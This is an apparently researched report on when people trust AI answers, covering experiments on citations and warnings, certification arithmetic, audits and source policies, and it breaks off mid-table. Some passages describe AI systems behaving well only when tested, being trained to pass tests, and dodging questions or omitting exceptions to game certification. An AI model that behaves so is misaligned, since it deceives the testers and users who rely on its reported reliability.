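People who overlooked a broken link didn't necessarily believe anything false, since the answer itself hadn't changed. But Google's answer about how governments fight inflation was wrong to begin with. It included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links clearly raised participants' trust in this answer, as they did on only two other topics, even though the title of one source showed the error.

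In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. About half of those who saw citations got links from web searches on the answer itself. The rest got random links that the software had found for other people's questions.

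Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People gave lower ratings to answers when they checked a citation by moving the mouse over it to see the page's address. Checking may not have reduced their trust, because someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to check it.

When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, about the same as answers without citations (7.73). Random citations therefore seem to raise trust mostly among people who don't check them.

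### Sources can also help people reject wrong answers

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a more encouraging effect. They asked 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A made-up AI system called Theta gave each person four right answers and four wrong ones. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

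| What Theta gave | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources moved people in the right direction on both kinds of answer. Explanations made people agree more whether or not Theta was right. (The high agreement with wrong answers in the top row is partly due to the questions, because the researchers picked ones that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.)

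Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the last two rows are closer to ordinary use. In those rows, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 6 points and raised agreement with right ones by less than 2.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Some people noticed these contradictions, but people still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

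### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing what people say with what they do. Li and Aral and Ding and colleagues mainly collected ratings, while Kim and colleagues also recorded which answer people finally chose. In their experiment, the ratings and the choices moved in opposite directions when Theta was wrong:

| Wrong answers without an explanation | No sources | Sources |
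|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own final answer (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.43 |
| Rating of how well Theta justified its answer (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.90 |
| Share who agreed with Theta | 78.2% | 68.2% |

People's choices show that sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers, though a researcher who had only the ratings might conclude that sources made people trust those answers more. Some of the added confidence was probably justified, because people who had read a source and rejected Theta's answer had good reason to feel surer.

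The benefit in Kim and colleagues' experiment also depends on good sources. Theta's links generally led to accurate, relevant pages, so people who opened one had a good chance of finding the error. In comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because the sources contradicted it. A link can't correct an answer if it is broken, irrelevant or leads to a page that repeats the same mistake. Audits of real products have found many citations that don't support the claims beside them.

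The ratings don't all show bad judgement, either. Li and Aral highlighted in orange the statements that conflicted with other evidence online, so it was reasonable for people to trust those answers less. In one version they also highlighted well-supported statements in green. Answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, answers with both colours scored about the same as answers with no highlights, and nearly all of the average fall of 0.16 points came from the orange-only version.

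### How often people open the sources

Sources can correct an error only if someone looks at them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, recorded this too, in an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them had help from a made-up AI search engine that linked to its sources. The available figures don't all measure the same behaviour:

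| Source | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Clicking a link | 26% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues (2024) | Clicking a link | 31% to 35% of answers |
| The Decoder, on the 2026 survey | Saying that one always or often clicks through from a chatbot | 4% of respondents |

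In the survey, 19% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from search engines. The 4% for chatbots covers all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news, so the rate among those who do is probably a good deal higher.

People may also overstate how much they check. In the 2024 experiment, participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they had clicked a link for only about half that many. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

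Averages also hide large differences between people. In the 2025 experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. Paid participants answering quiz questions may behave differently at home, where they might be in a hurry or care much more about the answer.

People who opened a source were less likely to accept Theta's wrong answers, but they still accepted nearly two thirds of them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for people without links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, in which case the links helped less than these figures suggest.

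### Search without visible sources

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people can't see any sources. In spring 2023 they asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used ordinary web search, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in text without links. The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

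On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long. On the last pair, 93% of the people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool. The tool gave a wrong answer to 27 of the 51 people in the AI group, and all 27 accepted it without asking again. Yet the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

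The 24 people in the AI group who chose correctly did so because the tool gave them correct information, rather than because they spotted an error. They often got that information by putting the question in their own words or splitting it into several queries.

In another experiment, the same researchers gave 120 people AI search tools and coloured the measurements in some of the answers. A number appeared in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the last pair, which the AI often got wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone, and 58% with red for doubtful numbers and green for the others. Most of the improvement came from people who saw red and searched again.

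These conditions were close to ideal, because Spatharioti and colleagues had set up the tool so that the first search on the last pair often gave wrong numbers marked in red, while later searches drew on correct figures. In ordinary use, a model can assign high confidence to a wrong number, and a second search can repeat the error. The colours had no clear effect on how reliable people said the tool was, so here too behaviour changed more than ratings.

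### When does a warning help?

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In the 2024 medical experiment, the AI was wrong on half the questions. One group saw plain answers. For a second group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and a third group saw more impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but". A fourth group had no AI and could search the web.

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
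|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People without the AI gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time, so not all agreement with it comes from relying on it. The personal phrase raised accuracy by 9 points over plain answers. The impersonal phrase had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. The group that saw the personal phrase was also less willing to use the system (2.91 on a 5-point scale, versus 3.25 for plain answers), which gives companies a reason not to add it.

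The people without AI did best overall only because the AI was wrong so often. When it was right, people with plain AI answers got 88.5% of questions right, compared with 77.9% for those without AI. When it was wrong, they got 33.0% right, compared with 64.7%. If people treated a better system in the same way, one that was right 90% of the time would give

0.90 × 88.5% + 0.10 × 33.0% = 83%

correct answers, compared with 77% without it. On these figures, the AI is worth having as long as it is wrong less than about 25% of the time.

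The warnings need a similar calculation. Kim and colleagues placed them at random, so a warning appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. Within each group, they compared people's accuracy on answers with and without one:

| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but": AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| "I'm not sure, but": AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but": AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
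| "It's not clear, but": AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The personal phrase cost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If w is the chance that an answer is wrong, adding the phrase changes people's accuracy by

8.4 × w − 3.0 × (1 − w)

points. With w at 50%, as in the experiment, accuracy rises by 2.7 points. If an advisor is wrong 10% of the time and puts the phrase on every answer, accuracy falls by 1.9 points. For the impersonal phrase, the fall would be 9.0 points.

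The personal phrase therefore helps only on answers with more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. That figure is rough, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of fairly small groups, and people might take a warning more seriously if they rarely saw one. It also applies only if accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful. An advisor should warn at a lower chance of error when accepting a wrong answer could be much worse, as with a medicine dose.

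All of these experiments took place between spring 2023 and August 2024, when far fewer people used AI every week than now. People who have used it more since then may have become better at spotting its mistakes, or may have stopped looking for them.

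## What would give the public good reason to trust such a system?

Most people lack the time or knowledge to check what an AI advisor tells them, so they need another basis for deciding whether to believe it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues that the aim should be to trust those who deserve it and refuse those who don't, rather than to increase trust. She gives the example of people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and would have done better to trust him less.

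Surveys of trust can't show who deserves it. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), O'Neill cites a British poll in which 90% of people generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. A patient still has to decide whether to believe one doctor about one treatment. Similarly, a pensioner who worked in two countries needs to know whether the pension office's AI advisor is reliable about such cases, and doesn't need an opinion about AI in general.

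*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as relying on a system to do something specific, which the paper calls a contract, and accepting some risk if it fails. Under these definitions, a system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so making the system worse would reduce the trust.

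Trust can match an advisor's reliability by coincidence, so a match isn't enough to show that the trust is warranted. Suppose a pensioner trusts the advisor because its website looks professional. A well-funded office may have both a good website and a good advisor, so the pensioner may come to no harm. But the pensioner would trust the advisor just as much if it got worse, so the trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust, changing how good the system is, and measuring their trust again.

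### What can people rely on if they can't check?

The public could judge an advisor by how it reaches its answers. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient only has to know that the studies are respectable and support the doctor's advice, not understand them. But this works badly if the patient never looks at the studies, and in the experiments described earlier, even random citations raised trust.

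The other option is to rely on the advisor's record. People then have to trust whoever tested it, and the test questions have to resemble the ones people really ask. *Project ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that people without technical knowledge may have to rely on track records or on endorsements from people and institutions they trust. An organisation with its own AI developers could instead repeat some of a company's experiments. A pensioner, for example, might rely on a consumer group, which relies on an auditor who has seen the system.

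In a text on a University of Cambridge website, O'Neill writes that every guarantee is incomplete, so at some point people just have to trust someone.

A single test score often isn't enough to show people whether to trust a particular answer. The British government's GOV.UK Chat went live in May 2026 and draws on 80,000 official pages. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that in tests about 90% of its answers matched official guidance in every detail. Dan Neidle, a tax expert, then asked it his own questions. It told him that a childcare scheme had no upper income limit, though parents lose eligibility at a £100,000 threshold. Neidle chose his questions, so his results don't contradict the 90% figure, but a parent earning £99,000 can't tell from that figure whether to believe the chatbot's answer about the scheme.

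### Certifiers, adjudicators and testers

Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution that could supply better evidence. A certifier examines a system before its release, and an adjudicator rules on disputed statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues propose a standard that requires systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

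| | Certifier | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Full access to the system before release | Records of its statements and their context |
| Skill needed | Judging how truthful a whole system is | Judging many disputed statements quickly |
| Source of authority | People treat certified systems differently | Power to punish violations |
| Weak point | The released system may differ from the certified one | Settling a dispute may take local evidence |
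| Danger if captured | Developers have to build approved views into their systems | Censorship of individual claims |

Capture could start with the appointment of politically sympathetic judges. If later rulings follow precedent, or rely on AI systems that those judges approved, the original bias could last a long time. Evans and colleagues therefore want rulings to rest on outside evidence. They would also let an AI system disagree with the adjudicator, as long as it tells the user it is doing so. Having several institutions would make it harder for anyone to control them all, but it would also increase the chance that someone captures at least one, which a developer could then choose.

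Evans and colleagues also suggest that testers try to get false statements out of systems already in use, much as consumer groups test products. Testers could catch a company that releases a different system from the one it had certified, and they could report failures to the adjudicator. Evans and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. An AI system could similarly behave well whenever a test seemed to be under way, so testers should use ordinary accounts and ask ordinary questions.

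Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to chatbots and compared the answers with official sources. Many answers were right, but the chatbots rarely indicated when they lacked the information to answer. One chatbot's answer wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

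### What a clean test can show

Suppose a certifier asks an advisor n questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the certifier finds the error rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

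| Test answers, with no errors | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| 30 | Error rate below about 10% |
| 300 | Error rate below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Error rate below about 0.1% |

Even good systems will often fail a test that allows no errors. An advisor with a true error rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit, but it would answer 300 questions without an error only 22% of the time. The certifier could allow one error, but would then need 473 answers to support the same claim.

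The limit also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. If 30 of the 300 questions are about people who worked abroad, the test supports only a limit of about 10% for those questions. Asking 30 questions in ten wordings each doesn't amount to 300 independent tests, because an advisor that gets one wording right will probably get the others right too.

A developer could exploit this arithmetic in two ways. First, it could have the advisor decline most of the questions, so the certificate should also state how many the advisor answered. Second, it could keep retaking the test. An advisor with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-question test, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts with fresh questions. The certifier should therefore publish failed attempts too.

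### What happens when the index changes

A test result applies only to the system that was tested. For a scaffolded advisor, that system includes the model, its instructions, the document index, the rules for ranking passages, and the tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company argues that testing the underlying model can't show whether the whole system is under proper control. It lists new model versions, retrieval sources and tools among the changes that should lead to a new assessment.

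Suppose the pension office passes a test with 300 error-free answers, which supports an error rate below 1%. It then splits its pages into passages differently, which changes the search results for a fifth of all questions. In the worst case, every answer to those questions is now wrong, so the old test supports only an error rate below 21%, the original 1% plus the affected 20%. The real rate is probably much lower, but the old test can't show that.

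If the office can identify the affected questions, it doesn't have to start again. About 240 of the original 300 answers should be unaffected. Adding 60 clean answers to affected questions brings the total back to 300 in the right proportions, and the office can again claim an error rate below 1%. AIUC generally prefers this kind of targeted retest when an institution can show that the rest of the system hasn't changed.

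This is much harder for an advisor that searches the open web, because other people change its sources every day and, as Pykälä and Kaski found, it may cite different ones each time anyway. A certifier could instead test continuously. Ten random questions a day would give 300 answers a month, but even if all of them were correct, they would support a claim only about the advisor's average accuracy that month. If a fault began yesterday, only ten or twenty of those answers could reveal it.

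### Schemes that already exist

Organisations began offering certificates and tests for AI applications in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched one that comes close to what a scaffolded advisor needs. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, it tests finished applications, including chatbots and retrieval systems, and can measure whether their answers are correct. The results therefore depend on the deploying organisation's documents and search software as well as the model.

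BSI gives its evaluation to the organisation that ordered it, so a pensioner would benefit only if the pension office published the results. BSI cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. By O'Neill's reasoning, this is weak evidence that validated tools deserve more trust.

AIUC launched a certificate, AIUC-1, in 2025. It requires outside experts to test for made-up statements at least every three months, according to the rule reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. That is frequent for an audit, but a pension office might update its index dozens of times between tests.

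Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises concerns about who controls certification. The company seeking a certificate chooses which agent to submit and who audits it. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated.

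AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a real incentive, but it works only for harms that lead to an insurance claim. Someone who starts drawing a pension at the wrong age because of a false answer may never find out, and AIUC would then lose nothing.

Singapore plans to vet the companies that test AI systems. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes an accreditation programme planned for launch by the third quarter of 2026. The programme would assess the companies' technical skill and finances and charge them no fees. Much of the testing involves getting around a system's safety rules, which is a different skill from finding a subtle mistake in an answer about pensions.

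Voluntary schemes may also struggle to attract participants. According to Fierce Healthcare, organisations in US health care are unlikely to seek AI accreditation unless regulators require it, and regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it.

### Tracing errors and correcting them

A certificate doesn't help someone who has already received a wrong answer. To correct the error, staff first need to know where it came from. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that would let anyone trace a claim through its citations to the original data. Retrieval makes tracing easier, because the software can record which passages it gave the model. But if a model also has to judge each citation along the way, its mistakes can accumulate.

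Provenance is probably more useful to auditors than to the public, since most people rarely open sources. AIUC recommends keeping records of what the system retrieved, which tools it called and what they returned. It would treat the model's account of its reasoning as unverified, because that account may not reflect how the system produced the answer. The pension office could use these records and a dated copy of the page to tell whether the page was wrong or the model misread it.

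A public error record could help people who can't read an audit. AIUC suggests that institutions classify incidents by cause, consequence, time to detection and correction. But a simple count of errors can mislead. An advisor with 50 known errors in a million answers may look worse than one with 5 in a thousand, even though its known error rate is 100 times lower. A company that looks hard for its own errors will also appear worse than one that doesn't. Random testing by outsiders would make the comparison fairer.

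People who find an error also need a way to get it corrected. The Patient Information Forum (PIF) says almost half of its members have seen inaccurate information about their subject in Google's AI Overviews. In The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework*, a health coalition says Google removed potentially dangerous content only after The Guardian investigated in January 2026. If this account is right, even experts needed a newspaper's help to get the content removed.

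An appeal process could set a deadline for a reply and have someone outside the company review disputed cases. After correcting a page the scaffolded advisor relies on, staff should also ask it the question again in several wordings, because search may still return an old copy or the model may still misread the new one. They could use the stored records to contact people who had received the wrong answer.

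### Access, money and politics

Outside auditors can learn a lot by asking their own questions, as the Open Data Institute did. But to estimate how often ordinary users get wrong answers, they need a random sample of real users' questions. This follows from Jacovi and colleagues' requirement that tests match real use. Those questions can be very private, so auditors might have to work on the company's premises or use copies with personal details removed.

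Auditors and source raters can have commercial interests too. Straight Arrow News' *This chatbot wants to be your newsfeed* reports that NewsGuard, which also rates news sites, launched a chatbot in June 2026. The chatbot uses only sources that NewsGuard considers reliable, and the publishers it cites will receive half of the profits. NewsGuard now competes with companies whose products it has tested, and publishers have a financial reason to want a good rating. NewsGuard's judgements may still be sound, but readers should know about these interests when they read its audits.

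Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) goes beyond disclosure and suggests a law against paying other companies to make their AI more favourable to the payer. Auditors could look for such favouritism with the "flip tests" in Forethought's *Design Sketches*. They would ask the same question twice, changing only the name of the company or political party, and check whether the answers differ.

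Such tests need many questions. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions about a pension plan, first attributing it to one party and then to another. The advisor calls the plan unaffordable 30 times for one party and 18 times for the other. That 12-point gap is barely larger than chance would be likely to produce.

The 2024 proposal adds that evaluators should check whether an advisor gives contradictory answers to different audiences, or becomes more evasive on politically sensitive questions. It also favours having institutions with different political affiliations verify the same system. People on each side could then consult an institution they already trust, although agreement between opponents wouldn't prove that an answer is true.

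### When trust comes too early

These safeguards may arrive after people have settled on an advisor. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) calls this danger trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust and grow to trust tools that are widely used, so a mediocre advisor that arrives first could keep its users after better ones appear, especially if it praises itself when people ask which advisor to use. Someone with a political agenda could also build an advisor that looks neutral and win people's trust before anyone notices the bias.

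Popularity is poor evidence of quality. In her 2009 lecture, O'Neill rejects the sort of advertising claim that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

Some tool will have the advantage of being first whether or not careful developers wait, so Forethought doesn't conclude that they should. It recommends making tools open to audit, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. The argument is plausible but rests on how reputations generally work, not on measurements of AI advisors. Jacovi and colleagues' test could supply such measurements. If a popular advisor became less accurate and its users trusted it just as much, that would be evidence of lock-in.

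Forethought's other main worry is that developers may optimise a tool for something other than truth without noticing. They can score a forecast once the event has happened, but it is much harder to tell whether an explanation made an idea clearer or just felt satisfying. If developers train a tool on users' ratings, it may learn to give explanations that merely feel satisfying. Having another AI judge the explanations may not help, because the judge's own subtle errors could pass into the tool and grow.

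This limits what a certificate can cover. A certifier can count how often the pension advisor gives the wrong claim age, but can't easily count explanations that push people towards waiting a year. Someone who knows that the advisor passed its factual tests may trust its explanations as well as its facts. Forethought's 2024 article suggests testing whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. If they systematically do worse, the advisor may be misleading them even if every sentence it wrote was true.

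### Cost and other objections

The most obvious objection is cost. If an expert needs ten minutes to check an answer, 3,000 answers take 500 hours, and each major change to the index adds to the cost. A company with a billion users could easily afford this, but a charity that advises 5,000 people might have to close its service.

Automated checkers are cheaper, but people would still have to review their false alarms. Checkers also miss some errors, so a test that finds none is weaker evidence of a low error rate. If a checker misses a fifth of wrong answers (a hypothetical rate, but similar to those in the tests described earlier), finding no errors in 3,000 answers supports only the claim that the error rate is below 0.125%, instead of below 0.1%. Small developers could more reasonably aim to show that the rate is below 1%, which takes a tenth of the work, unless an error could cause serious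 harm.

Evans and colleagues worry that expensive rules could slow down research and protect large companies from competition. They discuss having a government set the standard and letting private regulators compete to enforce it cheaply. But auditors can also compete by being lenient, and Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of an older security certificate. A government could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors. Penalties also have to cost more than compliance, or the rules will mainly burden the companies that follow them.

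Developers may also train their systems to pass the test. Certifiers can make this harder by keeping questions secret and replacing them often, and Forethought also suggests varying the methods. These precautions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. O'Neill describes how exam targets in British schools distorted the education they were supposed to measure. An advisor under similar pressure might give short answers that are never wrong but leave out an exception that a pensioner needs to know about.

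O'Neill also points out that public trust generally fell during two or three decades in which institutions became more accountable. She thinks this is partly because accountability often produces evidence that ordinary people can't use, such as medical consent forms that patients sign without understanding. Ordinary people couldn't use a 200-page audit of an AI advisor either, and a single star rating would leave out too much.

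The pension office could instead publish a short notice. It might say that in June an outside tester asked the advisor 300 questions, chosen at random from those people had asked, and that the advisor answered 270 and got none wrong. It would also say that too few questions were about working abroad to judge the advisor's accuracy on that topic, and that the office has changed its search software since the test. The 270 answers supported an error rate below about 1.1% for the advisor as it was before that change. A pensioner who had worked in two countries would know to phone the office.

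## Who decides which sources count?

The pension office can build its advisor on its own pages because it runs the scheme they describe. Few questions have such an obvious source. If someone asks whether raising the pension age would help the economy, an advisor could draw on a ministry, a trade union, a think tank or a newspaper, and somebody has to choose among them. Those choices make up a source policy, which sets what the system may search, how it ranks the results, and what it does when sources disagree.

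A developer can't avoid deciding how much weight each source gets. Suppose a search finds ten equally relevant pages, one from the ministry and nine from blogs. Weighting every page equally gives the ministry's page 10% of the total. Counting the ministry's page nine times gives it 9 / (9 + 9) = 50%. Equal weighting favours whoever publishes the most pages, though it may sound neutral.

### Companies and the publishers they rely on

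For most people, the company that runs the search engine or chatbot decides which sources count. Companies describe their ranking in general terms but rarely publish the weights or a full list of the sites they favour. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published formula would help anyone who wants to manipulate the results. Companies can also test a ranking change on far more questions than an outside body could, and undo it quickly. But outsiders can't tell whether a site dropped out of the answers because it was inaccurate or because linking to it was bad for business.

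Licensing deals can also influence which sources a system uses. OpenAI signed one with the Associated Press in 2023 and one with News Corp in 2024. Such deals pay for journalism and can give a system articles it couldn't otherwise use, but a local newspaper has little chance of negotiating one. The deals also don't guarantee accuracy. In the Tow Center's 2025 test of AI search tools, chatbots misidentified articles even from publishers that had signed deals with the chatbots' developers. An auditor could look for favouritism with a flip test that swaps a paid publisher's name for an unpaid one's.

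Anyone can reuse Wikipedia's text for free, but heavy users can pay for more convenient access. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and several smaller companies. The parties didn't disclose the financial terms, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*. The Decoder's *Some of the largest AI players are now paying Wikipedia* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's argument that open knowledge could be at risk if the companies that profit from it don't contribute.

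Publishers can also refuse access. The traditional method is a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that visiting software should not access, but compliance is voluntary. Blocking protects a publisher's bargaining position but can make AI systems' answers worse. Suppose 60 of the 100 pages on a topic are reliable and 40 aren't. If half the reliable pages block AI systems and all the unreliable ones stay open, the unreliable share of the available pages rises from 40% to about 57% (40 of 70).

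### Google's opt-out and the competition cases

Until 2026, a publisher couldn't keep a page out of Google's AI answers without also losing something in ordinary search. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains that one setting removed a page from AI Overviews but also removed the short extract under its ordinary search link. Another setting, Google-Extended, controlled whether a publisher's content could be used to train future Gemini models and had no effect on AI Overviews.

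On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers opt out and to credit them with clear links in AI-generated results. The CMA gave Google nine months to make all the changes. Google went further than required and offered the opt-out to websites worldwide by 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). Google says opting out doesn't affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search.

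Many publishers have hesitated to use it. The control covers AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and the AI summaries in its Discover feed together, and for now it applies to a whole site. etailment's *Google-KI-Opt-out* (2026) reports that publishers could see how often their pages appeared in AI features, but not how many readers clicked through. Google had until 3 December to give British publishers the click figures and has until March 2027 to offer finer controls. Opting out may also reduce a site's visibility more than Google's description suggests. A company that sells visibility tracking to publishers found carousels of top news stories inside AI Overviews in the US, so a site that leaves AI Overviews may also disappear from those carousels.

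In the United States, publishers have so far failed to win more control through the courts. Penske Media, which owns Variety and Rolling Stone, said that Google's AI Overviews had reduced its traffic and revenue and that it couldn't refuse them without leaving search. On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed its antitrust suit and a similar one from the education company Chegg. Press Gazette's *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* reports that the publishers alleged they were exchanging content for traffic but couldn't point to any agreement. Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement". He also found that Penske hadn't plausibly shown AI Overviews to be a separate product from search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*. He expressed sympathy for the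 publishers, and Penske can appeal.

Since December 2025, the European Commission has been investigating whether Google used publishers' content without proper payment or a real chance to refuse, and whether it gave itself better access than rival AI developers get (SCL, *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, 2025). In September 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use the opt-out (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Five French publishing and marketing groups filed their own complaint on 29 October. Their public statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). People close to the case told Journal du Net that traffic had fallen generally since the July launch in France,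 though by very different amounts from site to site (*Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google*). The Commission has no legal deadline for a decision.

These cases are mainly about money and market power. A regulator could make Google pay every publisher fairly without making it choose more accurate sources. The link requirement in the British order helps readers most directly, provided they open the links.

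### Wikipedia's rules and Grokipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors set their policy on sources in public. Their central rule is that readers must be able to check a claim against a reliable published source, and they prefer sources that are independent of the subject. When editors repeatedly argue about an outlet, they hold a discussion and record the outcome on a public list. In 2017, editors of the English Wikipedia decided that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable and that articles shouldn't normally cite it.

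Anyone can read that discussion and reopen the question with new evidence, which isn't possible with a company's secret ranking. But participants are self-selected and may share a political outlook. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, argued in 2025 that its source list shuts out conservative outlets and called for editors to abolish such blacklists. A list that rejects more outlets on one political side isn't necessarily biased, because the outlets may differ in accuracy. To settle whether the list is biased, researchers would have to check the accuracy of a sample of reports from accepted and rejected outlets without knowing which group each report came from.

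Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Its Grok model writes the articles or adapts them from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections but don't edit the text. An AI model can revise hundreds of thousands of articles faster than volunteers could, and it doesn't necessarily share their biases. However, one company controls both the writing and the source policy, and a bias in the model could affect every article.

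Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What Did Elon Change?*, compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that Grokipedia much more often cites sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's ratings partly assumes that those ratings are correct, which Grokipedia's supporters dispute. The Stormfront citations are harder to defend under any sourcing policy meant to ensure accuracy.

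Grokipedia's choice of sources can affect people who never visit it. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but it shows that OpenAI's chatbot sometimes uses xAI's AI-written articles as sources. When it does, a user who trusts OpenAI's choice of sources is also relying on xAI's.

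### How Community Notes looks for agreement

A community could also choose sources by vote, but the larger camp would then win every dispute. Community Notes, the system that adds corrections and context to posts on X, tries to avoid this. Users write notes and rate one another's as helpful or unhelpful. The software then fits a formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

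The software infers viewpoints from the ratings, without using anyone's stated politics, and gives similar numbers to people who tend to like the same notes. If a rater and a note have viewpoints on the same side, the last term is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. "Quality" is the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint don't account for. In the original version, a note needed a quality score of about 0.40 to appear publicly.

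Suppose camp A has 90 raters with a viewpoint of +1, and camp B has 10 with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.40, and every rater has a leniency of zero.

| Invented figures | Camp A likes it | Camp B likes it | All raters | Quality | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 80% | 89% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
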